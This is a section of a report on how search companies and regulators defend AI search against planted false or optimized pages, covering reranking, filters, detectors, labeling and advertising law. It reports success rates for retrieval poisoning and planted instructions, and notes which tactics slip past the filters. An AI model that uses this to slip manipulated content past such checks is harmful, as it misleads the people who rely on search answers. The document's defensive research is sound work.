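Search companies can block a page before retrieval, rank it lower, check it against other pages, or warn readers about it. Regulators can take action against whoever paid for it. All of these measures can also hurt honest publishers, who often use the same techniques as manipulative ones.

### Spam filtering

Google's spam policy covers pages created mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Evidence from outside the companies suggests that filters work well against older spam tactics. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites a study in which AI search engines filtered out 98.2% of traditional search spam at retrieval, though tactics aimed at the language model still got through.

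A false claim in a well-written article doesn't look like spam. ChatGPT and Google's AI search both cited the Fudan researchers' posts about an invented protocol, so at least some made-up content passes their filters.

### Reranking by agreement

A planted page usually has to resemble the reader's question to be retrieved, but it may not resemble the other pages on the subject. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, use this difference to rerank pages. Their program links each pair of retrieved pages with a weight:

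weight = max(similarity of the two pages − 0.4 × (first page's similarity to the question + second page's similarity to the question), 0)

Suppose two ordinary pages have a similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.5 each to the question. Their link has a weight of 0.42. A planted page with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.35 to an ordinary page gets no link to that page, because the weight would be below zero. Each page then repeatedly passes its score to the pages it is linked to, much as Google's original PageRank did with web links. The program starts with ten pages and keeps the five with the highest scores.

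The researchers planted one page with a wrong answer for each question. They also tested an older defence, keyword aggregation, in which the model answers from each page separately and a program combines the keywords from those answers. These are the results with GPT-3.5:

| Question set | Defence | Wrong answer given, with planted page | Correct answer, without planted page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 55.7% | 58.6% |
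| | GRADA | 3.0% | 62.0% |
| | Keyword aggregation | 2.0% | 48.0% |
| MS MARCO | None | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| | GRADA | 8.5% | 75.3% |
| | Keyword aggregation | 3.0% | 59.0% |
| HotpotQA | None | 59.0% | 64.3% |
| | GRADA | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| | Keyword aggregation | 11.0% | 68.3% |

The paper's summary gives a reduction of up to 80%, but some reductions were larger. For example, GRADA cut the success rate of planted instructions on Natural Questions from 98% to 2%. It took about 0.05 seconds per question, while keyword aggregation took over 11 seconds.

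GRADA's main drawback appeared on HotpotQA, where it lowered accuracy by 14 points even with no planted page. Those questions need facts from several pages, which may have little in common. GRADA could also rank the gardener's dandelion count too low if no other site has published anything like it.

GRADA also relies on planted pages being a minority. If ten blogs praise the same hot tub in similar words, they could raise each other's scores. TrustRAG, which removes groups of suspicious passages, was weaker against a single false copy, so an engine might need both kinds of defence.

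### Independent confirmation

Keyword aggregation limits one page's influence, but it counts pages rather than independent publishers. To count publishers, an engine would have to work out which pages share an owner or sponsor. Tang and colleagues did some of this from outside when they traced the Chinese network of promotional accounts. A company that runs both a publishing platform and a search engine, as Baidu does, should find this easier.

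### Treating every optimized page as an attack

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, try to cancel the advantage that a page gains from optimization. They train a reranker on sets of three pages: an original, its optimized version and another relevant page. For each page, they calculate:

r = log(page's ranking probability after training ÷ its probability before)

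If the optimized page's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.15, r is about −0.69. Training lowers the optimized page's r relative to the other two pages' values, while keeping those two values close together so that the order of the two pages changes little. The language model also receives written advice on using sources, which another model compiled from earlier successes and failures.

This defense cut the average attack success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% across seven optimization methods and five models, while the system kept 94.1% of its use of "benign" evidence.

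But Li and colleagues count a rewrite as an attack even if all its facts match the original. They say manipulation differs from optimization in its intent, which a reranker can't detect. If the gardener moved the dandelion count to the top of the page, this system might demote the page as it would a seller's. The 94.1% figure doesn't reflect such demotions, because the benign pages are the ones nobody optimized.

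### Looking for false claims

*Counter-GEO-Bench* separates honest optimization from false content. For each of 247 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote two optimized versions of a page, one that kept its facts and one that added a false claim. With no defence, the attack success rate averaged 55.7% across three open models, counting a hedged repetition of the false claim as half a success.

General safety filters barely helped. IBM's Granite Guardian lowered the rate by 1.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 lowered it by 3.2 points. Both screen for harmful content, which a false claim about an ordinary subject usually doesn't contain.

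NeMo Self-Check, based on an Nvidia tool, prompts the model to check whether its answer follows from the retrieved text. With Qwen, it blocked 3.2% of answers with a false page present and 4.9% without one. With Llama 4, it blocked 98.4% of answers even without a false page. It also can't catch an answer that faithfully repeats a false page.

Zheng, Zhao and Yang also trained a small filter on examples of both kinds of rewrite to remove passages that closely resemble the false ones. The filter lowered the success rate by 26.5 points, to about 29%, and hardly changed answer quality. It also worked on false pages written by GPT-5.5, so it isn't limited to one model's style.

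The filter doesn't look up facts, however. It probably responds to how the false claims were presented, often with fabricated authorities and citations, so a seller who states a falsehood plainly might get past it.

### Detecting promotional edits

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the 2023 query collection) tested three kinds of filter on edited descriptions, mostly of products. The first checks for promotional words such as "best". The second measures perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to a language model. The third uses a model to judge whether the text is meant to influence a ranking system or to inform a buyer.

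Perplexity exposed strings of garbled text but not fluent rewrites, which were more predictable than the originals. Most rewrites that added statistics also passed the keyword filter, so they got past both. The model judge caught many of these but missed others. The table converts the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B to places in a list of ten:

| Edit | Places gained | Flagged by keywords | Flagged by judge | Places gained after both filters |
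|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6% | 6% | – |
| Quotations | 0.9 | 40% | 76% | 0.1 |
| Statistics | 0.8 | 19% | 74% | 0.2 |
| Several styles combined | 1.1 | 74% | 31% | 0.1 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.7 | 31% | 10% | 0.4 |
| Automated search for the best addition | 1.6 | 43% | 22% | 0.7 |

The judge flagged about three quarters of the descriptions with added statistics or quotations, but only a tenth of those with an authoritative tone. If it treated real evidence the same way, a seller would do better to sound confident than to publish test results. The experiment can't show whether it would, because a model wrote the additions and may have invented some of them.

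Together, the keyword filter and the judge flagged 10% of unedited descriptions. The judge's error rate also varied with the products. A threshold meant to flag 5% of unedited descriptions flagged 43% in one collection. Nobody in the study tried to fool the judge, so sellers who did might get more edited descriptions past it.

### Detecting optimized pages

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a detector for optimized web pages that assesses the whole page. They found that some existing detectors mostly detected AI writing. Pangram's rate of wrongly flagging unoptimized pages, for example, was 77 percentage points higher when AI had written them.

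To correct this, they trained their detector on pairs of pages. The score it gave a page had to rise when someone optimized the page for AI search, but stay about the same when a model only corrected the grammar and phrasing. This training raised the detector's F1 score, which accounts for both missed pages and false alarms, from 0.862 to 0.944 out of 1. The gap in false alarm rates between unoptimized AI-written pages and human-written ones fell from 26 percentage points to 11. The published figures imply that the detector still wrongly flags about 11% of the AI-written pages, compared with at most 1% of the human-written ones.

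The researchers ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 898 of them, or 8.9%. The rate was 16.4% among pages marked as modified in 2026, but only a fifth of all the pages had a usable modification date.

How many of the 898 were optimized depends on the detector's false-alarm rate. In a separate test, it wrongly flagged 3 of 281 unoptimized pages, about 1%. At that rate, about 100 of the 898 would be mistakes, and at a rate of 5%, more than half would be.

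The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of 54 Amazon pages. Amazon's sellers have more reason to optimize, but the detector may also be flagging ordinary product listings because they differ from the human-written pages used in training, which came from Wikipedia and established publishers. The researchers say their system is meant for transparency and risk analysis, not automatic blocking.

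They also checked the links on flagged pages, since a site can make a false claim look well supported by linking to another page created to back it up. About 69% of the links led to sources that were hard to verify or had little editorial accountability. But the researchers didn't check links on unflagged pages, so the figure doesn't show that optimized pages have worse sources than other pages.

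### Warning the reader

Search operators can keep a page in the answer and label it to alert readers to a problem. An assistant could write "according to the manufacturer" beside a claim, or note that all the pages it found praising a hot tub appear to have the same sponsor. Labeling a page harms an honest seller much less than removing it does.

Assistants already give some warnings, but not reliably, as Guerra and colleagues' test of data voids showed. A label also depends on the engine identifying who is behind a page. Labeling only the sellers who disclose their interest could make those who hide it look more independent.

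### Advertising and election law

Existing law can apply to some of this content because people can read it too, even if the seller wrote it mainly for machines. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 rule on reviews bans fake reviews and testimonials. It also bans businesses from presenting review sites they control as independent, which could cover a hot-tub maker that secretly owns a "best hot tubs" site.

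First Page Sage's arrangement is different because the blogs typically belong to its other clients. The commission's endorsement guides fit it better, since they call for clear disclosure of connections that readers wouldn't expect. But an assistant can still drop the disclosure when it repeats the praise. Martinez warns that sponsored content can influence AI answers without the disclosure that conventional advertising requires.

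Sponsor labels on political advertising have the same problem, since they don't help a voter who sees only the chatbot's summary. US federal rules require a campaign that pays to place a message on someone else's website to include a notice of who paid. The paid placements that Visigent proposed would probably need this notice in a federal race, though state law governs a race for governor. The European Union's 2024 regulation on political advertising also requires labels that identify the sponsor.

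Disclosure rules for publishers therefore need a matching duty on search companies to pass the disclosures on. A regulator could check this fairly easily by publishing labelled test pages, asking assistants about them and counting how often the answers include the label.

### The cost to small publishers

The main objection to strict filters, raised by Martinez, is that they may penalise small publishers for describing their own products honestly. A well-known manufacturer can rely on reviews and news coverage, but a small one may have only its own website. Small manufacturers may also be more likely to use AI to write their pages, which would expose them to more false alarms.

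Even a fairly accurate filter can do small firms more harm than good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pages from small firms are manipulative, and a filter catches 60% of those but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It would remove 30 manipulative pages and 95 honest ones. The 10% is the combined error rate that Nimase and colleagues found on unedited descriptions, and the other numbers are invented.

Weak filters don't necessarily help small firms either. Martinez points out that they favour whoever can publish the most, and a small manufacturer can't compete with a network that produces hundreds of thousands of articles.

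When a detector flags a page, a search engine could reduce the harm by looking for confirmation before removing it. The engine could also keep using the flagged page for plain product facts.

Martinez proposes judging defences by their false alarms and their effects on competition and the diversity of sources, as well as by how many attacks they stop. He also wants audits of how defences affect different kinds of publisher. An auditor could run the same questions with a filter on and off, then publish how many honest pages the filter removed and how much of the citation share moved to the largest sites. Readers and regulators could then see the trade-off if, for example, a filter halved the number of manipulated answers but doubled the largest sites' share of citations.

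More concentration isn't always bad. Medical answers, for example, should probably rely on a few good sources, so an audit would need to report results by subject. Outsiders can already measure concentration, as Grossman and colleagues did for Google, but they can't turn off a company's filters to see what caused it. That part of the audit requires the company's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand access.

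<!-- Note to the editor: the research for this section did not reach advertising or election law, 2026 enforcement, or the companies' current documentation (Perplexity's is missing entirely). The legal rules under "Advertising and election law" are stated from general knowledge and need checking against the current texts before publication. The Google policy is recalled from earlier sections. -->
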